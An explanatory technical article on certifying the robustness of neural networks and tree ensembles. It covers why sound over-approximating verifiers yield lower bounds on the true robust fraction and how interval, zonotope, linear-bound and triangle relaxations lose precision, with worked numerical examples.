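# Certifying neural networks and tree ensembles by over-approximation: why the results are lower bounds and how large the gap can be

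## What is being certified, and what is a certified fraction?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a digit to a scanned image or "malware" to a file. Classifiers that learn from data can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still assign a different label when someone alters an input slightly. Certifying a classifier on an input means proving that no alteration up to a stated size changes the label. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. Researchers usually report its results as the certified fraction, which is the share of inputs for which it found a proof.

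The certified fraction depends on the verifier as well as the classifier. Verifiers fast enough for large models mostly compute an over-approximation, which is a larger set containing all the outputs the classifier can produce when the input is slightly altered. They then check whether every output in this larger set gives the same label. Some inputs fail this check even though no small alteration changes their label. The gap is the difference between the true fraction, which includes those inputs, and the certified fraction, which doesn't.

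### Networks and trees

Neural networks and tree ensembles both take as input a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The model computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer takes the vector z from the previous layer, forms W·z + b with a fixed weight matrix W and bias vector b, and passes every entry of the result through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, v), keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. In the standard definition, which *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), also uses, the last layer has no ReLU and its outputs are the scores. Everything in such a network except the ReLUs is linear, so once we fix which ReLUs are active (positive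 input) and which are inactive, the whole network is a single linear function.

A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each internal node. The input goes one way if the feature is at most the threshold and the other way if not, until it reaches a leaf that holds the scores. Each comparison bounds one feature from above or below, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval per feature.

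An ensemble combines many trees. Gradient-boosted trees add up the leaf values. Random forests either average the scores or let each tree vote for its top label. With two labels, one number per leaf is enough. The ensemble adds the numbers, and the sign of the total determines the label.

### Region, stability, robustness and margin

The verifier checks the property over a set of inputs called the region, which must be defined exactly for a proof. The region usually contains every input in which no feature differs from the test point by more than a number ε. This set is called the ball of radius ε in the l-infinity norm, though it is shaped like a box. Around the point (0.5, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, the region is the rectangle in which the first feature runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5.

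Other regions are possible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the field's annual contest that starts with a sentence and generates rewordings with the same meaning. It then turns them all into vectors and uses the smallest box around the vectors as the region.

A classifier is stable at a test point if every input in the region gets the same label as the test point. It is robust there if that label is also correct. Many papers use "robust" for both, though the figures for the two sometimes differ. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, measured both on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A small random forest of five trees, each at most five levels deep, was stable on 20.2% of the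 images and robust on 18.0%. For the other 2.2%, the forest gave the same wrong label to every input in the region. For a more accurate forest of 25 trees, each at most 25 levels deep, the figures were 39.4% and 39.3%.

The margin is the score of the expected label minus the highest score of any other label. If the smallest margin anywhere in the region is positive, the label is safe. If it is zero, the expected label ties with another somewhere in the region, so the label is not safe. Ranzato and Zanella show an image of a 7 for which changing pixels by at most one brightness step each makes their forest score 2 and 7 equally, and they count this as a successful attack.

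Suppose a toy network has two features and two labels. Label A has the score max(0, x₁ + x₂), and label B has the score max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (0.5, 0.4) the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.8. Over the rectangle above, the margin is lowest along the edge x₂ = 0.3, at 0.6. The network is therefore stable at this point for ε = 0.1.

### Why testing cannot settle it

In the toy network we can find the lowest margin by hand. In a real one, the obvious thing to try is running the classifier on lots of inputs from the region. But a region of real numbers has infinitely many points, and whole-number features hardly help. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255. If each pixel may go down one step, stay as it is or go up one step, the image has up to 3 to the power 784 variants, or about 10 to the power 374. ("Up to", because a fully black or fully white pixel can move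 in only one direction.)

A cleverer search follows the slope of the scores towards a wrong label. If it finds a counterexample, meaning an input in the region with a different label, the classifier is not stable there. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence of stability, because the search may have missed one. For example, SoundnessBench, a benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' contest, contains deliberately planted counterexamples that standard searches have trouble finding.

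### What a verifier can answer

A verifier that reasons about the whole region at once can certify an input, refute it by producing a counterexample, or leave it undecided because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse.

A sound verifier proves only properties that hold. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answers "undecided" is sound. A complete verifier also decides every case correctly, given enough time. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses this distinction to divide the field into constraint-based and abstraction-based methods. Constraint-based methods translate the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it exactly. Abstraction-based methods, also called approximate methods, run the network on a whole set of inputs at once.

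The contest's scoring gives an idea of how much the field values soundness. Ladner and colleagues award a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, give nothing for an undecided case, and deduct 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

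### Why exact checking is expensive

People use approximate verifiers because complete ones can take too long. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Each combination is an easy linear problem, but there can be far too many to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduces a complete verifier that can skip many of these combinations in practice. It also shows that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, and none can unless P = NP.

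Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete puzzle. It consists of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with the three entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU is enough to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. Add this up over all n clauses and the total reaches n only when every clause holds. (A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly as well.

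In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out gaps in the published proof, including its unproven assumption that a counterexample can always be written down compactly. They repair the proof by guessing the state of each ReLU instead of the input, which leaves an ordinary linear program to solve. They also strengthen the result by showing that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, and if that number has a fixed limit, exact checking takes only polynomial time.

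Trees show a similar pattern. A single tree is easy to verify. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance from the test point to the box of each leaf with a different label and takes the smallest, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. But an ensemble of K trees with n leaves each has up to nᴷ combinations of leaves, and the verifier has to determine which of them some input in the region reaches.

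Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, again by reduction from 3-SAT. For a formula with m clauses, they build m trees, one per clause. In each tree, the leaf where the clause fails holds −m and every other leaf holds +1, so a single failed clause makes the sum negative.

Exact checking can still be feasible on a given model, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It does mean that a complete verifier with a time limit will leave some inputs undecided, as an approximate verifier does.

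### Over-approximation and where it came from

The approximate approach predates the interest in neural networks. Cousot and Cousot (1977) developed it in *Abstract interpretation* for analysing ordinary computer programs. An analyser runs the program on a simplified description of many values, such as "this variable lies between 0 and 10", rather than on one value at a time. At every step, it makes sure that the description still covers everything that could happen.

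Over-approximation can cause what program analysts call a false alarm, a warning about an error that no run of the program can produce. The introductory web page *Abstract Interpretation* explains why this is unavoidable for programs in general: the underlying problem is undecidable, so no tool that always finishes can be both sound and complete. Complete verifiers do exist for ReLU networks and tree ensembles, and the only obstacle is their running time.

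*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea to neural networks. Its analyser encloses all the altered versions of an image in one geometric shape, passes the shape through the network layer by layer, and checks whether every point of the final shape has the same top label. Unlike earlier sound analysers, it could handle convolutional networks, the standard type for images. Ranzato and Zanella later applied the approach to tree ensembles with a tool called silva.

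The toy network shows how an input ends up undecided. If we widen the region to ε = 0.25, the smallest margin is 0.3, so the network is still stable. A crude verifier that bounds the two scores separately gets at least 0.4 for A and at most 0.6 for B, which proves only that the margin is at least −0.2. No input in the region produces both extremes at once, but bounding the scores separately discards the information needed to rule that out.

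### Two different fractions

Papers turn such outcomes into a percentage in two ways. In the common one, the verifier checks a region around each point in a test set, and the certified fraction is the share of points it certifies. If a point must also be classified correctly to count, the share is usually called certified or verified accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues give current figures for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, and α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier that won the contest, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The network labelled 83.54% of the unaltered images correctly. The verifier certified 66.04% of the images and timed out on 6.58%, so the true fraction is between 66.04% and 72.62%.

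The second kind of fraction is a share of the input space. The verifier divides the space of all possible inputs into boxes, tries to prove the property on each box, and adds up the volume of the boxes where the proof succeeds. If the features take only finitely many values, it can count inputs instead. This fraction makes most sense when the property should hold everywhere, as with a controller that has to be safe in every state it could enter.

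The certified percentage of a test set and the certified percentage of the input volume cannot be converted into each other. A test set represents the inputs people expect the model to receive, while volume weights every possible input equally, and most possible inputs to an image classifier look like random static.

Suppose both features of the toy network range from 0 to 1 and the property is that the network returns label A. The verifier divides the input square into four equal squares and bounds the two scores separately on each. In the upper two, where x₂ is at least 0.5, the lowest possible score for A exceeds the highest possible score for B, so the verifier certifies both. In the lower two, the bounds overlap, so it certifies neither. The certified fraction is therefore 50%, but the true fraction is 100%, because the network returns A everywhere except for a tie along the bottom edge,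 which has no area.

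## Why is the certified fraction a lower bound on the true one?

On the toy network's square, the verifier certified 50% when the true fraction was 100%. A sound verifier can certify less than the true fraction, but never more. The proof follows a set of inputs through the model one operation at a time and then counts the certified inputs.

### Following a set through the model

A verifier stores a region as a short description called an abstract value. For a box, it is a list of intervals, one per feature. The concretisation of an abstract value a, written γ(a), is the set of all points that fit the description. When a is the pair of intervals [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5], γ(a) is the toy network's region for ε = 0.1.

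Each operation f in the model, such as an addition or a ReLU, then needs a counterpart F that works on abstract values. Ranzato and Zanella call F a sound approximation of f if, for every abstract value a and every point x in γ(a),

f(x) is in γ(F(a)).

So F must include every output that f can produce, though it may also include outputs that f never produces. A sound way to add the intervals [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂] is to return [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂], and a sound way to apply a ReLU to an interval is to apply it to both ends. Returning the whole number line every time would also be sound, but it would be useless. An operation can have many sound counterparts, and according to *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), there is in general no single best one.

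Now suppose the model applies f and then g, and that F and G are their sound counterparts. For any x in γ(a), f(x) is in γ(F(a)) because F is sound. Since G is also sound, g(f(x)) is in γ(G(F(a))). Applying F and then G is therefore sound for f followed by g. The same argument applies to every later operation, so the final abstract value covers every output the model can produce on the region.

In the toy network with ε = 0.1, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.7, 1.1] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. The ReLUs leave the first interval unchanged and clip the second to [0, 0.3]. Label A therefore scores at least 0.7 and label B at most 0.3, so the margin is at least 0.4. The true minimum is 0.6, so the bound is loose, but it is still positive, which is enough to certify the input.

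If any F in the chain is unsound, the argument fails. Designers of verifiers have had to prove by hand that each F is sound for networks of any shape. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProveSound, a tool that automates these proofs by turning the soundness condition into a query for a standard logic solver. ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the code that implements them, so the code can still contain errors, such as rounding a bound in the wrong direction.

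### From score intervals to a single label

At the end, the verifier typically has an interval for each label's score. Ranzato and Zanella discard a label if another one dominates it, meaning that the other label's lowest possible score is strictly greater than this label's highest possible score. They give an example with four labels:

| Label | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 4 to 6 |
| ℓ₂ | 0 to 2 |
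| ℓ₃ | 5 to 7 |
| ℓ₄ | 1 to 4 |

Label ℓ₃ scores at least 5, which rules out ℓ₂ and ℓ₄. Only ℓ₁ and ℓ₃ remain possible, since ℓ₁ might score 6 while ℓ₃ scores 5. The comparison has to be strict because labels can tie. For example, ℓ₁ alone could not have ruled out ℓ₄, since both might score exactly 4.

This rule never discards a label that the classifier can return. Suppose the classifier returns label i for some input x in the region. Then i scores at least as high at x as any other label j. The highest possible score of i is at least i's score at x, and the lowest possible score of j is at most j's score at x. So the highest possible score of i is at least the lowest possible score of j, and j does not dominate i.

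If the verifier rules out every label but one, every input in the region must get the remaining label, because the classifier always returns at least one. The test point is in the region, so that label is also its own, and the classifier is stable on the region. Ranzato and Zanella's theorem is slightly more general because it allows for a tie at the test point. If the remaining labels are exactly those the classifier returns at the test point, no input in the region can get any other label.

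Some verifiers look for the smallest margin by solving an optimisation problem. They relax the constraints that describe the network, so they minimise over a set that contains all the real possibilities and some impossible ones. The extra possibilities cannot raise the minimum, so if the relaxed minimum is positive, the true one is too. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) express this in *Cascading Robustness Verification* by saying that such verifiers have no false positives.

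### Why a stable input can fail the check

The converse is false. When we widened the toy region to ε = 0.25, the verifier could not rule out label B, even though every input in the region gets label A. B is a spurious label, meaning one that comes from the over-approximation and not from the classifier.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives another example, a small robust network with one input, whose label is the sign of its output. For each of the input intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3], interval arithmetic bounds the output only to [−1, 1], so it cannot rule out either sign.

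So when two labels remain possible, the classifier may be unstable or the computed set may just be too large. An over-approximation can still prove instability once the region is split. Ranzato and Zanella's tool silva splits it into smaller boxes and checks each one. If silva rules out the test point's label on a box, every input in that box is a counterexample, and silva can return any of them. This can't happen before the split, because the whole region contains the test point.

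### From single inputs to fractions

Every input that a sound verifier certifies is stable, so the certified inputs are a subset of the stable ones. A subset can't have more members than the set that contains it. Dividing both counts by the size of the test set gives

certified fraction ≤ true fraction.

This concerns only the inputs in the test set, and carrying the figure over to other inputs takes a further statistical step.

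The subset argument also lets us pool verifiers. If at least one sound verifier certifies an input, the input is stable, so we can count every input that any of them certifies and still have a lower bound. Maleki and colleagues built a tool that does this. It first tries a fast verifier based on linear programming (LP), which optimises under linear constraints, and then a much slower one based on semidefinite programming (SDP), which can also account for how the ReLUs depend on one another. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.25, LP certified 14% of the images, SDP certified 22%, and the two together certified 36%, with no overlap. SDP is the tighter method and should in principle have certified every image that LP did, but Maleki and colleagues report that it often failed to converge.

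When the fraction is a share of the input space, we measure volume instead of counting inputs. The certified boxes lie inside the set where the property holds, so as long as they don't overlap, their total volume can't exceed the volume of that set. The same is true if we give more weight to inputs that are more common in practice.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives a small example of certifying that a network gives two people the same label if they differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. The network assesses job applicants by interview score (1 to 5), gender, and years of experience (0 to 5), so there are 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. When the verifier analyzes all 30 pairs at once, its bounds are too loose to decide any of them. After splitting the pairs by interview score, it certifies the 12 with a score of 4 or 5, or 40%. Another split adds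 the 6 pairs with a score of 3, raising the certified fraction to 60%. With so few pairs, we can also run the network on every one. Both applicants get the same label in 24 pairs, so the true fraction is 80%.

Kim and colleagues' tool also looks for boxes where it can prove that every pair gets two different labels. The share of such boxes is a lower bound on the unfair fraction, and subtracting it from 100% gives an upper bound on the fair one. Anything the tool leaves undecided could be fair or unfair. In a credit-approval example in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* by Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), the analysis finds no age bias on 54% of the input space, finds bias on 21%, and leaves out the remaining 25% because it would take too much computation to analyse. The unbiased share is therefore between 54% and 79%.

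### Which way each figure can be wrong

Papers report several quantities besides the stable fraction, and some of them are upper bounds. Ranzato and Zanella divide the test set into four groups by whether the label is correct and whether it is stable. The table below adds robust error, the share of inputs that are not robust. The last column uses Ranzato and Zanella's results for a random forest of 50 trees, each at most 25 levels deep, which labelled 96.5% of the MNIST test images correctly.

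| Quantity | Inputs it counts | What certificates give | For the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | correct and stable | lower bound | at least 41.5% |
| Vulnerability | wrong but stable | lower bound | at least 0.1% |
| Fragility | correct but unstable | upper bound | at most 55.0% |
| Breakage | wrong and unstable | upper bound | at most 3.4% |
| Robust error | all except correct and stable | upper bound | at most 58.5% |

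Accuracy is known exactly, because measuring it takes only one run per test image. Fragility is accuracy minus robustness, so a robustness figure that may be too low gives a fragility figure that may be too high, here 96.5% − 41.5% = 55.0%. The same reasoning applies to breakage, with the error rate in place of accuracy and vulnerability in place of robustness.

silva is a complete verifier, but Ranzato and Zanella gave it only one second per image and it left about 3% of the images undecided. They therefore report robustness as 43.0% ± 1.5. The lower end counts the undecided images as not robust and the upper end counts them as robust.

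The name "vulnerability" is confusing because it refers to a kind of stability, but it is a reminder that a certificate concerns the classifier's consistency, not its correctness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby.

A ratio of two certified counts can be above or below the true ratio, even when the verifier is sound. Suppose that 50 of 100 test inputs are robust and another 10 are stable but misclassified, so that 83% of the stable inputs have the correct label. A verifier that certifies 20 of the 50 and all of the 10 would put this share at 67%. One that certifies 40 of the 50 and none of the 10 would put it at 100%. The error can go either way because the denominator is an estimate as well as the numerator. Certified robustness as a share of the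 correctly labelled inputs is still a lower bound, because we know that denominator exactly.

### Attacks give the other bound

An attack succeeds on an input by finding a point in its region that the model labels wrongly. Every input on which the attack succeeds is therefore not robust, so 100% minus the attack's success rate is an upper bound on the true robust fraction. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verifiers as approaching the same number from opposite sides. An attack that found a counterexample whenever one existed would amount to a complete verifier.

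Occasionally the two bounds meet. On the network from Maleki and colleagues' example, with ε changed to 0.15, SDP certified 84% of the images. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the slope of the scores, succeeded on the other 16%, so the true robust fraction is 84%. More often, some inputs are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

### Unsafe inputs and rankings

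A low certified fraction does not show that a model is unsafe. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested verifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, allowing each pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range. For a network they had trained to withstand the PGD attack, their LP verifier certified 0% of the images and their SDP verifier 82%.

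Inputs that even a fairly tight verifier fails to certify tend to be closer to a mistake. Raghunathan and colleagues measured how far the attack could lower the margin on each image. On average, it lowered the margin to 1.2 for images that SDP had not certified and to 4.5 for those it had. This tendency doesn't prove anything about any particular image.

Certified fractions can't rank models either. Suppose model A has a certified fraction of 40% and a true fraction of 90%, while model B has 60% and 65%. Someone who saw only the certified fractions would choose B, although A is robust on far more inputs. Both lower bounds are correct, but the gap is 50 percentage points for A and 5 for B.

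Something close to this happened in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment. Besides the PGD-trained network, they tested Grad-NN, trained to do well on a bound on the slope of the scores, and LP-NN, trained to do well on an LP bound. They report the share of images that were not certified, which the table converts into certified fractions.

| | Grad-NN | LP-NN | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
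| Certified by the slope bound | 65% | 7% | not applicable |
| Certified by LP | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Certified by SDP | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Withstood the PGD attack | 85% | 82% | 91% |

Grad-NN's certified fraction is far higher than LP-NN's under the slope bound, far lower under LP, and the same under SDP. Either network could be the more robust, since the true fraction is between 80% and 85% for Grad-NN and between 80% and 82% for LP-NN.

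Comparing the robustness of LP-NN and the PGD-trained network requires an upper bound for one and a lower bound for the other. The attack shows that LP-NN is robust on at most 82% of the images, and SDP shows that the PGD-trained network is robust on at least 82%. Up to rounding, the PGD-trained network is therefore at least as robust as LP-NN, even though its LP-certified fraction is 0% and LP-NN's is 78%.

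## How are neural networks over-approximated, and where is precision lost?

Raghunathan and colleagues' LP verifier certified 0% of the images on a network where their SDP verifier certified 82%. Both verifiers were sound, so the difference came from how loose their bounds were. Verifiers enclose sets of values in different shapes, and tighter shapes usually take longer to compute. The main shapes, roughly in order of increasing precision and computing time, are intervals, zonotopes, pairs of linear bounds, and the triangle relaxation.

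### A small example

A single ReLU is enough to compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

The function y + ReLU(x − y) computes the maximum of x and y. If x is larger, the ReLU outputs x − y and the sum is x. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is y. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses this function to study how precise a verifier can be. When x and y each range from 0 to 1, the true range of the output is [0, 1].

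A verifier's bounds determine what fraction of test inputs it can certify. Suppose the expected label scores a constant c across an input's region and the only other label scores max(x, y), so the margin is c − max(x, y). There are six test inputs, with c = 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1, and each has the unit square as its region. The smallest margin for each input is c − 1, which is positive for all but the first, so the true fraction of robust inputs is 5/6. A verifier that can only prove that max(x, y) is at most U certifies the inputs with c > U.

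### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron, and nothing about how neurons vary together. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, compute an affine layer W·z + b from the midpoints μ = (l + u)/2 and radii r = (u − l)/2 of its inputs:

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r.

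Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. For a ReLU, the method applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it grows linearly with depth and, for fully connected layers, quadratically with width.

In the example, x − y lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1]. Adding y, which also lies in [0, 1], gives [0, 2]. But the sum could reach 2 only if y and the ReLU were both 1, and the ReLU is 1 only when x = 1 and y = 0. The calculation misses this because it treats the y inside the ReLU and the y outside it as unrelated numbers. With an upper bound of 2, it certifies only the input with c = 2.1, which is 1/6 of the inputs.

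Interval analysis can also lose precision by dropping the correlation between values. Mirman and colleagues isolate this loss in their formal definition of the method. Copying a number x produces the pair (x, x). If x ranges over an interval B, these pairs form a diagonal line, but interval analysis replaces that line with the full square B × B.

Interval analysis can lose precision even without a ReLU. Suppose a layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from two inputs between −1 and 1. The possible pairs of outputs form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Interval analysis replaces the diamond with a box whose coordinates both run from −2 to 2, which has twice the area. The box includes impossible outputs such as (2, 2), which would require x₁ = 2.

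Applying the same layer again gives the sum and difference of the first layer's outputs, which are 2x₁ and 2x₂ and lie between −2 and 2. Interval analysis starts from the box and gives −4 to 4. Every further pair of these layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times too wide. The overestimate rarely grows this regularly in a network with ReLUs, but interval analysis loses precision in the same way whenever a layer produces a set that is not a box.

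Gowal and colleagues subtract the two labels' last-layer weights, which turns the margin into a single affine function of the last hidden layer, and then bound that function. This takes little computation, and the resulting bound is at least as tight as the one obtained by bounding the two labels' scores separately, and often tighter.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of correlations by writing every neuron in terms of shared noise symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. For the unit square,

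x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.

Affine layers are then exact, because we can add and subtract the coefficients. For instance, x − y = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. In the diamond example, the second layer would return exactly 2x₁ and 2x₂.

A stable ReLU, meaning one that is active on the whole region or inactive on all of it, is also exact. The method loses precision at an unstable ReLU, whose input v has a range [l, u] that includes both negative and positive numbers. Its graph has a bend, which a single affine expression can't reproduce. The standard method encloses the graph between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l):

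λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ λ(v − l).

It then adds a new noise symbol for the position between the lines. In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so the lines are v/2 and v/2 + 1/2, and the ReLU becomes

0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

Adding y gives 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which ranges from 0 to 1.5. The −0.25e₂ from the ReLU cancels half of the 0.5e₂ from y, a cancellation that interval bounds don't account for. The verifier now certifies three of the six inputs, those with c = 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1.

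The zonotope discards the connection between e₃ and the other symbols. When the ReLU's input is −1, the true output is 0, but the two lines allow any output from −0.5 to 0.

The new symbols also make the method slower than interval analysis. Each unstable ReLU adds one, and every later neuron may need a coefficient for it. With L layers of n neurons each, there can be about nL symbols, and the work grows roughly as n³L². This is still manageable for fairly large networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a zonotope verifier that took 133 seconds on average on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons.

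### Linear bounds with back-substitution

The two lines around a ReLU don't have to be parallel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron. Their methods, called CROWN and DeepPoly, are mathematically identical according to Baader and colleagues. For an unstable ReLU the bounds are

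λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line is the same as the zonotope's. For the lower line, both methods pick λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. This means λ = 1 if the input range extends further above zero than below it, and λ = 0 if it extends further below.

To bound a neuron, the verifier starts from its formula and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative. It then replaces the ReLU's input with its own formula in terms of the previous layer, and continues until only the network's inputs are left. This is called back-substitution. In the example it gives

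y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The lower bound is 0 for either choice of λ, so linear bounds also certify 3/6.

Back-substitution settles the case that intervals left undecided in the toy network from the start. Label A scores max(0, x₁ + x₂) and label B scores max(0, x₁ − x₂). For ε = 0.25, x₁ runs from 0.25 to 0.75 and x₂ from 0.15 to 0.65. The ReLU for A is always active. The input of the ReLU for B runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so B's score is at most 0.6(x₁ − x₂ + 0.4). The margin is therefore at least

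x₁ + x₂ − 0.6(x₁ − x₂ + 0.4) = 0.4x₁ + 1.6x₂ − 0.24,

which is never below 0.1 on the region. The true minimum is 0.3, but 0.1 is enough to certify the input, whereas bounding the scores separately gave −0.2.

Singh and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers. From inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, it computes

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
- p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a − b),
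- the scores p + q + 1 and q.

Substituting back to the inputs gives an upper bound of 3 on a + b, while adding the separate bounds on a and b gives 4. DeepPoly bounds the scores by [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which would allow a margin of −1. But if the verifier forms the margin before bounding it, q cancels and p + 1 remains. The margin then lies in [1, 4], so the verifier can certify the region.

The verifier must bound each unstable ReLU's input before it can draw the ReLU's two lines, so it runs a separate back-substitution for each neuron. Zhang and colleagues give the total time as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons, so doubling the width multiplies the time by about eight, and doubling the depth by about four. In their tests, verifying a network with over 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core.

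The choice of λ affects how large a radius ε the verifier can certify. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN, which chooses λ separately for each neuron, with an earlier method called Fast-Lin, which gives both lines the same slope, as the zonotope does. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average radius certified with CROWN was 26% larger.

The line with the smaller area can still give a looser bound. For example, max(x, y) − (x + y)/2, the amount by which the larger number exceeds the average, has a true minimum of 0. Setting λ to 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5, while λ = 1/2 gives 0. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the ReLU's output.

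Newer verifiers therefore adjust the slopes. α-CROWN, the basis of the contest-winning α,β-CROWN, does this by gradient descent to tighten the bound on the final output. Every slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

### The triangle relaxation

An unstable ReLU has two natural lower bounds, since its output is at least 0 and at least its input v. DeepPoly keeps only one of them because keeping both would double the number of combinations with each added ReLU. A neuron that sums 20 unstable ReLUs would have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lower bounds.

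The triangle relaxation keeps both. It requires the output z of an unstable ReLU to satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

These constraints describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. To avoid writing out all the combinations, the verifier keeps every neuron as a variable and passes the constraints to a linear programming solver, which finds the smallest margin that satisfies them all.

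This relaxation preserves every linear relation between neurons, within a layer and across layers. It loses precision because it no longer requires each ReLU's output to equal max(0, input) exactly. It also leaves out the joint behavior of several ReLUs, which semidefinite and multi-neuron relaxations partly capture.

For max(x, y), the solver's upper bound is again 1.5, at x = y = 1. The ReLU's input there is 0, but the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5. The triangle relaxation therefore certifies 3/6, no more than the two methods that need less computation. Baader and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for the same function would make the relaxation's bounds exact on every box.

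The next table compares the methods on three quantities. The last column shows the margin in Singh and colleagues' network, and every method forms the final expression before bounding it.

| | max(x, y) | max(x, y) − (x + y)/2 | Margin p + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 5 |
| Zonotopes | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 4 |
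| Linear bounds (λ = 0 or 1) | 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 4 |

Zonotopes are more precise than linear bounds in the second column but less precise in the third, where their lower bound is worse than even that of intervals, so neither zonotopes nor linear bounds are always more precise. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the others everywhere if they all start from the same bounds on the ReLUs' inputs.

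That precision takes a lot of computation. The linear program has a variable for every neuron, and the verifier must first compute the bounds l and u that define the triangles. Solving two more linear programs for each neuron gives the tightest bounds. On small networks, solving linear programs for every neuron took Zhang and colleagues orders of magnitude longer than running CROWN.

### Splitting the region

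Treating the cases x ≥ y and x ≤ y separately removes the remaining error in the example. When x ≥ y, the ReLU is active, so the output is y + (x − y) = x. When x ≤ y, it is inactive, so the output is y. Both outputs are at most 1, and the bound is now exact. The verifier certifies all five safe inputs, and for c = 0.9 the point x = 1, y = 0 is a counterexample.

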